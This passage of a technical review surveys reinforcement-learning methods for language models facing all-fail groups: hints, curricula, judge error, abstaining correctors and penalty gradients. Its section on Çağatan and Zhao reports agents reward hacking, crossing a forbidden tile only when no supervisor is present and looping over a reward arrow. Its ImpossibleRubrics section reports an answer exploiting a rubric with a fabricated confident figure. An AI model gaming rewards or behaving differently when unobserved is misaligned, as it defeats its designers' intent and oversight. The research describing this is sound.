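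Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested two direct ways of training a model on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on single attempts but made the model's answers less varied. After about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model solved fewer problems within 64 attempts. The second method, reinforcement learning on the solutions with importance weights, was often unstable.

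### Hints and partial solutions

A hint avoids much of this, because the policy still generates the part it learns from. In Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, the trainer gives the policy the opening of a correct solution, lets it finish, and updates only on the continuation. The trainer also keeps training the policy on the original problems without hints. The openings often contain the one idea that the policy almost never produces by itself. In their examples, accuracy stays near zero until the opening includes that idea, then jumps.

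Setlur and colleagues found that practice at finishing solutions also helped a model start them, even when they trained it only on problems with openings attached. They call this back-generalization and attribute it to the model using the same parameters to produce both parts. Compared with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, their method, PrefixRL, reached the same training reward with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions. It also finished more than 45 percentage points higher on the original training problems, with no openings attached.

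Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, put a partial solution in the prompt and tell the model to build on it. They had found that a 4-billion-parameter model got no right answer in 32 attempts on more than half of a widely used set of mathematics problems. On their hard training problems, a model trained with POPE solved 10% more within 16 attempts than one trained the standard way.

Later methods differ mainly in when they help the model and how much. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only for prompts where every sampled answer in the group fails. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with a full pass through the data without hints, then shows the model the first part of the reference solution to each problem it failed. It keeps a guided answer only if that answer scores higher than every unguided one, so a useless hint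 uses some sampling but doesn't affect the update.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, argues that one success per group is too modest a target. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the update is strongest when half the answers in a group are correct, so his trainer keeps the success rate near 50% by adjusting the length of the partial solution given to the model. The model gets less help as it improves, and the help shrinks to zero over roughly the last fifth of training. With the same training compute, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on new problems, and one with 1.7 billion reached 1.6 times. This comparison excludes the compute for a one-time test to set the starting length.

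### A success that belongs to the hint

Hints bring back a milder form of the mismatch. The policy writes the continuation itself, but in response to a prompt that includes a hint, which it won't have after training. The model could become very good at finishing solutions from a hint without getting any better at finding them unaided.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write the hints. That model receives a failed attempt, and its training favours hints that lead to successes that depend little on the hint. Agrawal and colleagues instead use an importance weight, which is each token's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. An answer that mostly copies the hint therefore gets little credit.

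If the pass rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, an exact correction for the hint multiplies the credit for a success by $p/q$ on average, and the penalty for a failure by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. When a hint raises the pass rate from 1% to 50%, a success therefore keeps 2% of its credit on average, and the penalty for a failure nearly doubles.

That has a consequence worth working out. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the averages of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over right and wrong answers to the prompt without the hint. Since $p\,\bar s_+=\nabla p$ and $(1-p)\,\bar s_-=-\nabla p$, the corrected update, with $q$ as the baseline and no normalization, is on average

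$$(1-q)\,p\,\bar s_+-q\,(1-p)\,\bar s_-=(1-q)\nabla p+q\nabla p=\nabla p.$$

Averaged over enough samples, an exact correction gives the gradient that the trainer would have got without any hint. It can change how noisy that gradient is, but it can't teach a solution that the policy has no chance of writing without the hint. Agrawal and colleagues instead apply the weight token by token. The weight usually stays much closer to 1 that way than it would over a whole answer, so hinted successes keep more credit than an exact correction would give them.

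They compared their method with their own versions of PrefixRL and POPE, training on hard problems like the 595. The table shows percent accuracy on a single attempt without hints.

| Model size (parameters) | Tested on | GRPO | PrefixRL | POPE | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | New problems | 27.8 | 28.4 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 7 billion | Training problems | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
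| 3 billion | New problems | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 3 billion | Training problems | 1.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | New problems | 17.6 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| 1.5 billion | Training problems | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The correction did best on new problems at every model size, and at the two smaller sizes PrefixRL fell slightly below plain GRPO. But the 3-billion-parameter model with the correction learned almost nothing about the hard problems it trained on, while POPE got a model of the same size to 6.1% on them. This is roughly what the algebra implies. The results for the two smaller models come from one run each, so the exact gaps may change with more runs.

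### Easier tasks first

Another way to get a first success is to change the task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a map with ten branches of ten points each, all meeting in the middle, and asked for the path to the end of one branch. The model never succeeded, and three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. Two of them score each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, so every step scores zero when that chance stays at zero. Scoring the steps with a stronger model produced a signal, but the answers degenerated into repeated characters.

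Then they mixed in smaller maps, with five branches of five points, and the model learned both tasks with plain Dr. GRPO. A model trained only on the smaller maps already solved about 65% of the large ones.

Training on other easy maps did not help with the large ones. When the easy maps had two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When they had five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Training on every size together worked, so the developer doesn't have to guess which easy maps will help.

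Sun and colleagues found the same thing with their puzzles. They trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the family it had never solved. Training on an intermediate family about matching color patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, which is also about patterns, while training on one about comparing numbers led to almost no success.

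Adding easier problems seems to work less well in mathematics. When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones, the model solved fewer of the hard ones than when it trained on those alone. They attribute this to interference, in which updates keep improving performance on problems that already earn reward and hold back progress on the rest. One search procedure solves all the maps, but two mathematics problems may have no useful method in common. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, but training on the hard problem alone was still faster. Staged training looks promising when a developer can generate easier versions of the same task, but unpromising when the easier problems are simply different ones.

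### Finding out what went wrong

All of these methods assume that low scores come from the policy, but when a judge assigns the scores, they could also come from the criteria. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built HarnessRL for open-ended tasks such as medical advice and role-play, where a judge scores each answer against a rubric of written criteria. A separate language model examines the scores and the task's history and selects what to change.

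If no current or earlier answer meets a criterion, HarnessRL adds guidance for the policy, such as an example answer. In a task about filter paper, no answer at step 55 named a required chemical reaction, so HarnessRL showed the policy the criterion and some reference answers. It removed them at step 130, once answers met the criterion. If every answer to a task keeps meeting the criteria, HarnessRL samples that task less often. If a criterion separates the answers but rewards something superficial, such as opening with praise, it rewrites the rubric.

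It also tests changes before adopting them. New guidance must raise the current policy's average score on the task by more than chance variation would. A rewrite of a superficial criterion must lower the score of the answers already sampled, because higher marks from a new rubric are not evidence of improvement.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HarnessRL averaged 64.5 on held-out tasks, compared with 57.8 for GRPO and 61.5 for the best alternative. On five outside benchmarks, HarnessRL averaged 49.8, GRPO 43.9 and the best alternative 47.0. Each HarnessRL step took 1.6 times as long as a GRPO step, but the model reached its best outside score in 17.5 hours, compared with 20.4 for GRPO.

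Very little of this seems to come from rescuing failed groups. Wang and colleagues compared how the reward ranked pairs of answers with how a stronger judge ranked them. At the end of training, 12.0% of pairs were tied at a low score under GRPO, compared with 10.5% under HarnessRL. The share of pairs that received different rewards but didn't match the stronger judge's ranking was 34.0% under GRPO and 27.2% under HarnessRL. Across twelve training methods, the share of low ties had almost no relation to final scores, while agreement with the stronger judge predicted them very well. On these tasks, a bad rubric was a bigger problem than a policy that couldn't find a good answer.

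### When the policy never tries the safe route

A wrong reward can also keep a model from ever starting to search for an acceptable answer. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small grids described in text. In some grids, the training reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted.

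In one grid, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and the training reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The models took the short route and never discovered the safe route around the tile. In another grid, an agent is supposed to complete laps of a track but also earns reward for passing an arrow. The models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models earned about 22 points this way, but their hidden reward was near zero. Completing full laps would have raised it to about 50.

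Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, so they tried to make the model explore more. On the grid with the supervisor, they told it to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, but still settled on the shortcut once it found it. Showing it ten past steps instead of two made no difference, and neither did a small bonus for varied output. A bonus ten times larger made the text incoherent. When Qu and colleagues used such a bonus on hard mathematics problems, the model's output became more and more random, but it didn't solve more of them.

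The supervisor grid has a reward problem as well as an exploration problem, though, because finding an acceptable answer helps only if the reward then ranks it above the others. A trainer that samples until it finds a high reward would stop at the shortcut, because the shortcut earns one. Even if somebody added a safe run to the group, the shortcut would score higher whenever the supervisor was away, and GRPO would make the safe run less likely.

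In a third grid, the reward does match the designers' aim, and a better sample might well have helped there. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into water. It loses a point for every step, and entering water ends the run, so an agent that walks straight into the water loses fewer points than one that wanders. GRPO reinforced walking into the water as the least bad result, and models with up to 7 billion parameters got stuck doing this. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but other runs of the same model didn't reliably repeat it.

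## Whether judges can rank bad answers

Defenders of the relative update think score differences among bad answers carry information about quality, while advocates of a gate attribute most of them to judge error. Which side is right depends on how large the real quality differences are compared with that error. A judge that easily separates good answers from bad ones may be close to guessing when every answer is bad.

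### The chance of a correct ranking

Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by $d$, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$ to each score. The difference between the two scores then has a mean of $d$ and a variance of $s^2+s^2=2s^2$, so the judge ranks A above B with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the gap is half the size of the error, the judge gets the order right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

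Finding the best answer in a group is harder than ranking a pair. The last column of the table is for the case where one answer is better by $d$ than seven others of equal quality.

| True gap | Judge ranks a pair correctly | Better answer gets the top score of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5% |
| Half the error | 64% | 24% |
| Equal to the error | 76% | 39% |
| Twice the error | 92% | 71% |
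| Three times the error | 98% | 92% |

If the quality of the answers in a group also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation $q$, the judge ranks a randomly chosen pair correctly with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{q}{s}.$$

This gives 97% for the clear group in the case for a gate, where quality varied ten times as much as the error, and 59% for the near-tied group, where $q$ was 0.03 and $s$ was 0.1.

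GRPO compares each answer with the group mean instead of with one other answer, which is a slightly easier comparison because the mean averages out some of the error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often an advantage then has the right sign. For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean, the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

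where SNR is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the error. In a group of eight, the sign is right 78% of the time at a ratio of 0.5 and 86% at a ratio of 1.

Zheng and colleagues call these figures a best case, partly because most answers lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Averaging over all the answers in a normally distributed group lowers the 86% to about 75%, which is also the chance of ranking a random pair correctly at that ratio. The researchers also expect correlated errors within a group to reduce accuracy further. But an error that all eight answers share does no harm, because the trainer removes it by subtracting the mean.

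### Rewording an answer can change its score

Zheng and colleagues ran experiments suggesting that having a judge score the same answer twice can badly underestimate its error. They wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting needs, then made 55 versions of each plan that kept the facts and quality the same and changed only the presentation, such as the order in which the plan discussed the travellers.

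One of the three judges, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, so a test that repeated the same text would have measured its error as zero. But changing the order of the travellers moved one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored five orderings of the same plan between 3.5 and 8.3. A trainer that uses repeated scores of identical text to set a minimum spread would therefore set it too low.

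In the larger travel groups, rewording changed the scores of bad plans less than those of better ones. With eight travellers, the standard deviation across rewordings was about 0.5 points for bad plans and about 1.05 for medium and good plans. With two travellers, the scores of bad plans varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.93, compared with about 0.77 for medium and good plans.

Steadier scores don't necessarily mean better rankings. Bad plans had average scores between about 2.5 and 3.2, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the scores varied less because they were already near the bottom of the scale. That would shrink real differences between plans as well as errors. They also told the judge to score plans that broke a firm requirement and plans with substantial fabrication in the same band, 3.0 to 4.9, which leaves little room to separate one kind of failure from another.

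### Errors that more scoring can't remove

Averaging $m$ independent scorings divides the standard deviation of the judge's random error by $\sqrt m$. If two answers' true scores differ by half the standard deviation of a single scoring's error, the judge would rank them correctly 64% of the time with one scoring of each and 92% of the time with 16.

That doesn't work if the judge consistently overrates some kinds of answer, such as long or confident ones. Suppose this bias favours the worse answer by $b$. The chance of a correct ranking becomes

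$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(d-b)\sqrt m}{s\sqrt2}\right).$$

When the judge's bias toward the worse answer ($b$) is larger than the quality gap between the two answers ($d$), scoring them more times makes the judge more likely to rank them in the wrong order. For example, if the gap is half the random error in a single score and the bias equals that error, the judge ranks the answers correctly 36% of the time after one scoring and only 8% of the time after 16.

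Bias in the judge is a particular problem for groups in which every answer fails. A one-point bonus for sounding confident can reverse the ranking of answers worth 2.0 and 2.5, but not of answers worth 2 and 9. Training can then make the problem worse, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rubric that rewards confidence. The benchmark has 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why that conclusion can't be drawn. A model writes a scoring rubric for each task, and a judge applies it.

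One task requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contains no prevention trials and no such number. The generated rubric nevertheless gives 15 points for a percentage with one decimal place, 15 for avoiding any hedging and 20 for answering that the preventive effect is 0.0%. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave a probability of 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer scored 36, and applying the same rubric again would repeat the mistake.

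A different rubric might not make the same error. Qin and colleagues had the model Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 especially difficult tasks, and on 27 of the tasks, attacks succeeded against some of the six but not others. Scoring each answer with several rubrics might therefore average out some errors that a single rubric makes consistently, though the attacks in this test were tailored to each rubric.

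### When none of the samples is honest

Those attacks came from a model that tried to exploit the rubric. Qin and colleagues also ran a gentler test on 18 of the difficult tasks. A model that was not given the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each task, the judge scored them, and a separate model checked the answers for dishonest claims.

Of the five answers to each task, the one the rubric scored highest was a violation in 5 of the 18 tasks (28%), compared with 44% for a random choice. In those 5 tasks, none of the answers was honest. In the other 13, the model had written at least one honest answer, and the highest-scoring answer was never a violation.

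The 13 successes are encouraging, but a true failure rate of up to about 20% could still produce no failures in 13 tasks. The result also depends on the model that checks for violations. In another test, Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping the rubrics, attacks and scores fixed, and the measured rate of successful attacks rose from 33% to 76% or 67%, depending on the replacement. Deciding whether an answer is acceptable can therefore be as uncertain as ranking it.

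This experiment tested selection, not training. Selecting a violation once leaves the model unchanged, whereas GRPO would reinforce the highest-scoring violation in each of those five groups if the scores differed. Qin and colleagues didn't measure how that affects a model over many updates.

### Finer scores break ties without being more accurate

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge's scores differ at all. The study trained models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions, using groups of eight answers. In the standard setup, the judge considers each rubric item separately, giving an explanation before deciding whether the answer meets it. The reward is the weighted share of items met.

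Across the two models, two judges and two subjects, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers within a group tied, but all the answers tied in only 2.6% to 8.4% of groups. A rule that drops fully tied groups would therefore rarely apply in this setup, unlike in the mathematics runs with right-or-wrong rewards, where often more than half of the groups tied. The rates depend heavily on how the judge works, though. In one setting, when a judge gave verdicts without explanations, 69.4% of pairs and 38.8% of groups tied.

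The lack of ties is weak evidence that the rankings are accurate. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, the judge gets each one right 85% of the time, and one answer actually meets one more item than another. The judge then ranks the better answer higher about 55% of the time, ties the two about 22% of the time, and reverses them about 23% of the time. Excluding ties, nearly three in ten rankings are wrong.

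Zhang and colleagues also had the judges rate each item from 0 to 10 instead of marking it met or unmet. This reduced tied pairs in all eight settings. Accuracy, measured against the combined verdicts of three stronger models, rose in three of four settings with the weaker judge and fell in all four with the stronger one. Accuracy isn't strictly comparable between the two scoring methods, because a 0-to-10 rating that is off by one point loses only a tenth of the credit.

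Even so, models trained on the ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of 8 with the stronger judge. Most of the gains were small, but they give some support for learning from fine differences. The results combine all groups, however, so the gains could come entirely from finer distinctions among good answers.

A more direct test would give a judge pairs of failed answers whose true order is known and measure how often it ranks them correctly. Zheng and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues report no such test. The data that Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) built for *Correct Is Not Enough* could be a starting point. For each of 6,000 mathematics and programming problems, they paired a good line of reasoning with several deliberately flawed ones, such as one with an arithmetic slip and one that ignores a case. But a language model assigned the quality scores,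 so a judge's agreement with them would partly reflect shared mistakes.

### Removing the division in practice

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation raised the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a learned judge's scores. On general instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The correction for length matters because both the learned judge and GPT-4o, the separate model that judged the test, might favour longer answers.

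The same change helped with two other versions of the reward, which also favoured answers that differed from the rest of the group. The length-corrected win rate rose by 5.3 points with one and 3.5 with the other. With exact right-or-wrong rewards on competition mathematics, average accuracy rose only from 23.4% to 23.5%.

The contrast is consistent with judge error causing the harm, but other differences between the runs could also explain it. The mathematics runs used a different model and different data, and their right-or-wrong rewards can't produce the tiny differences that graded scores can. Adding known amounts of noise to the same graded reward would test the idea more directly. Removing the division also affected every group, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from groups in which every answer was bad.

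### A corrector that can abstain

In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a judge can reject every answer. They started from a method that trains a policy on mathematics problems without known solutions. The policy writes 32 answers to each problem, and the trainer rewards the most common final answer, which reinforces a mistake when that answer is wrong.

TRUER trains a second model, called a rectifier, on a separate set of problems with known solutions and then freezes it. The rectifier reads one solution that reaches the most common answer, scores it from 0 to 9, and accepts the answer if the score is 5 or more. Otherwise, it checks the second most common answer. If it accepts neither, it abstains and all 32 rewards become zero, so the group has no reward gradient, although the KL penalty still applies.

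Shen and colleagues compared the rectifier with majority voting on the same answers, collected over 2,880 visits to problems while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Majority voting rewarded 4,012 wrong answers, and the rectifier rewarded 1,081. But the rectifier also reduced the number of usable groups, meaning those with differing rewards, by 18%, from 2,557 to 2,105. It abstained on 357 visits where the majority was wrong and on 99 where it was right, so nearly four in five abstentions were justified.

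The rectifier's second choices were less reliable. After rejecting the most common answer, it accepted the runner-up 73 times, and 25 of those answers were wrong. In one case, it rejected the answer 2 but gave the answer 1, which was also wrong, the highest possible score. The correct answer was 501, which none of the 32 attempts had reached.

A version that abstained after a rejection, without checking the runner-up, had 70.0% accuracy on single attempts, compared with 70.5% for the full method and 69.6% for majority voting. The gap between the simpler version and the full method was within the margin of error. But the simpler version solved 94.3% of problems in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 91.9% for the full method. That difference exceeded the uncertainty from the choice of problems, though each version was trained only once. It suggests that accepting a doubtful second choice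 may narrow what a model can do.

Three of five other runs lost a larger share of their usable groups. The table compares separate training runs, so some of the loss comes from changes in the model's answers, not only from abstention. Accuracy is for a single attempt on the problems the model trained on, without access to their solutions.

| Model and problems | Usable groups, majority vote | Usable groups, TRUER | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, TRUER |
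|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | 930 | 636 | 56.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME24 | 1,179 | 530 | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC23 | 651 | 569 | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-L5 | 1,197 | 1,094 | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | 630 | 415 | 49.5% | 60.2% |

Accuracy rose in every case, even when the number of usable groups fell by more than half. The AMC23 and AIME24 sets have only 40 and 30 problems, but TRUER also scored higher with all three random seeds that Shen and colleagues tried for the first row, by an average of 4.6 points. Losing those groups did less harm than rewarding so many wrong answers would have.

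Results depend heavily on the quality of the rectifier. Before its special training, the 4-billion-parameter rectifier accepted 52% of the wrong answers produced by a model trained with majority voting. Afterwards it accepted 18%, but it also withheld 10% of correct answers, up from 5%. With an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter rectifier, the policy reached 19.0% accuracy on AIME24, below the 20.2% from majority voting.

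Abstaining also can't supply an answer that the policy doesn't find. On one algebra problem, most attempts gave the answer 0, and the rectifier correctly withheld the reward on all eight visits to the problem. The few correct attempts tied with other answers for second place, and TRUER's rules don't let the rectifier check tied answers. After training, the model still got the problem wrong in all 32 attempts, as did the model trained with majority voting.

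## Where updates on bad samples move the model

When training penalizes a bad answer, the direction in which the model moves depends on which other answers it was already likely to give, and that can be good or bad for training. Part of the case for skipping a failed group rests on the suspicion that updates from bad answers push the model in an arbitrary direction, which isn't true of penalties, at least.

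### One penalty and four answers

Suppose the policy can give only four answers to a prompt. A, B and C are bad and have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. D is good and has a probability of 0.01. A language model computes such probabilities from raw scores called logits, using the softmax function:

$$\pi_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The trainer samples A and gives it an advantage of −1. Differentiating $\log\pi_A$ gives $1-\pi_A$ for A's own logit and $-\pi_j$ for each of the others, so a penalty step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

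$$\Delta z_A=-\eta\,(1-\pi_A),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,\pi_j\quad(j\neq A).$$

With $\eta=1$, A's logit falls by 0.40, while those of B, C and D rise by 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.439, 0.442, 0.108 and 0.011. B gains 88% of the probability that A loses, C gains 11% and D gains less than 1%. The model's most likely answer is now B, which is also bad.

Likely answers benefit twice. Their logits rise more, and any given rise in a logit adds more to a large probability than to a small one. For a small step that penalises answer $a$, the probability of any other answer $j$ changes by approximately

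$$\Delta\pi_j\approx\eta\,\pi_j\Big(\pi_j+\pi_a-\sum_k\pi_k^2\Big).$$

The bracket is negative when the penalised answer is fairly unlikely and another answer dominates, as the unit steps in the table show.

| Penalised answer | A (bad) | B (bad) | C (bad) | D (good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.0100 |
| A | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.0110 |
| B | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.0075 |
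| C | 0.708 | 0.262 | 0.023 | 0.0065 |

Penalising B or C makes the good answer less likely and A, the model's worst behaviour, more likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ren and Sutherland call this kind of shift "probability squeezing".

The earlier result that penalising wrong answers raises the pass rate on average still holds for small steps, because the trainer samples A more often than B and C together, and penalising A helps D. Averaged over the answers the trainer might sample, a step of 0.1 raises D's probability from 0.010000 to 0.010007, while a step of 1 lowers it to about 0.0095. Even with the smaller step, a single penalty moves D's probability up or down by at least twenty times the average gain.

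### Training on penalties alone

Penalties can still work very well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. In one run, which they call negative sample reinforcement, they used only the wrong answers and gave each a reward of −1. In another, they used only the right answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

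| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only on penalties for wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. It also kept the model's answers varied, so the model still solved as many problems within 256 attempts as it had before training. Training only on right answers lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less convincing, because the test has only 30 problems and the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem.

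Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same softmax gradient as in the four-answer example, applied to each token. A penalty on one token passes its probability to the tokens that the model already considered likely. The factor $1-\pi$ also protects what the model is sure of. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets only a hundredth of the full push, so penalties do little damage to grammar and common phrases. (RL-ZVP gives its heaviest penalties to just such tokens, so those penalties do less than their size suggests.)

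This mechanism helps when the right answer is already likely, even if it isn't the most likely. If B were the good answer in the example, the same penalty on A would raise B's probability from 0.30 to 0.442 and make it the most likely answer. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained was often in this situation. Before training, it solved 88.4% of the MATH test problems within eight attempts. If the training problems were about as hard, only around one group in nine had no correct answers at the start. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about penalizing wrong answers on problems the model can often solve than on problems with a pass rate of 1%.

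Zhu and colleagues found similar results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer either directly or after a long stretch of reasoning. They trained it in the direct mode. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it reached in its reasoning mode before this training. Training on right answers alone didn't improve it.

Penalties alone also stop working eventually. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of updates. Also rewarding right answers, at a tenth of the normal weight, avoided the decline and produced a single-attempt score of 76.6% on MATH, slightly above GRPO. They tested mainly Qwen models, and only with right-or-wrong rewards.

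Inside GRPO, penalties act alongside rewards for better answers, and their role may change. To study this, Wang, Wang and colleagues took the answers that a model gave at the end of training and checked whether earlier updates had moved the model towards them. Their score multiplies two gradients:

$$\delta=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal L.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{end}}$ is the model's loss on its own final answers, and $\mathcal L$ is the part of the training loss under study. A positive score means this part pushed the model towards where it ended up. In a method that uses only penalties to make a model forget unwanted text, the score was positive at every checkpoint. In GRPO, the penalties had no such stable target and mostly offset the push from the rewarded answers, which may help keep the model exploring. But the final answers can be wrong, so a positive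 score isn't evidence that the model improved.

### Right answers that lose probability

The four-answer example treats each answer as a separate option with its own logit. In a real model all answers depend on the same parameters, so penalising one answer also changes similar ones directly. For a small step, a penalty on the wrong answer $y^-$ changes the log-probability of a right answer $y^+$ by about

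$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the right answer becomes less likely too.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update changes the likelihood of right answers. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the groups that contained both right and wrong answers. For each group, they made one update, measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers, and reset the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, right answers became less likely on a sizeable share of the questions, even though the update rewarded them. On two Qwen models, many right answers barely became more likely. When Deng and colleagues set the negative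 advantages to zero, so that the update no longer penalized wrong answers, the likelihood of the right answers usually rose much more.

The worst cases were questions whose wrong answers were nearly right. One asks how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong answer identifies primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of this answer equally, including those in the steps that a right answer also needs.

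Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty on the tokens that most resembled the right answers in the model's internal representations. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 41.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 33.9% to 36.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger gain is fragile because it comes from six extra problems on two small tests, and results on the other three got worse overall. Removing every penalty lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average to 39.8%, so the penalties helped on balance in those runs.

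*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn more from near-miss wrong answers than from random ones. But a near-miss also shares the most with a right answer, so penalising all of it does the most unintended harm to what the model gets right.

All-fail groups probably make this worse, although Deng and colleagues excluded them. In a mixed group with one success in eight, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the steps that the success shares with the failures get some support. If all eight fail and each gets a flat penalty of −1, those steps get no support. Deng and colleagues' correction can't help here, because it needs a right answer in the group for comparison.

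### Training on coin flips

Another worry with relative updates is that the judge's errors may decide which answer the trainer reinforces when a group is nearly tied. Researchers have tested the extreme case, where the reward has nothing to do with the answer.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO while giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, versus 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards.

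Changing the chance of a reward from 50% to 30%, 70% or even 0.1% gave similar gains at different speeds. At 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight would tie, with every sample getting the same reward. But when only one sample in a group was rewarded, normalization would give it an advantage of +2.65. With no rewards at all, every group tied and the model did not change.

The gain seems to come partly from the model doing more of something it could already do, which was to reason by writing Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers did this, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training on random rewards, over 90% of its answers used code. If every answer had used code, and code answers had been no more accurate than before, accuracy would have risen only from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of the reported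 gain.

The reported starting score may also have been too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, reports a dispute over whether the untrained model should score 49.4% or 64.3%. Zhu and colleagues measured 63.2% for the same model on the MATH test set. If the starting score was 64.3%, the final 70.8% would be a gain of 6.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat the untrained model's score with better prompting.

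Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test data leaking into pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the model for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model gets them right only after training, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain.

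In theory, random rewards shouldn't move the model anywhere on average. The advantage is independent of the answer, so

$$\mathbb E\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=\mathbb E[A_i]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=0.$$

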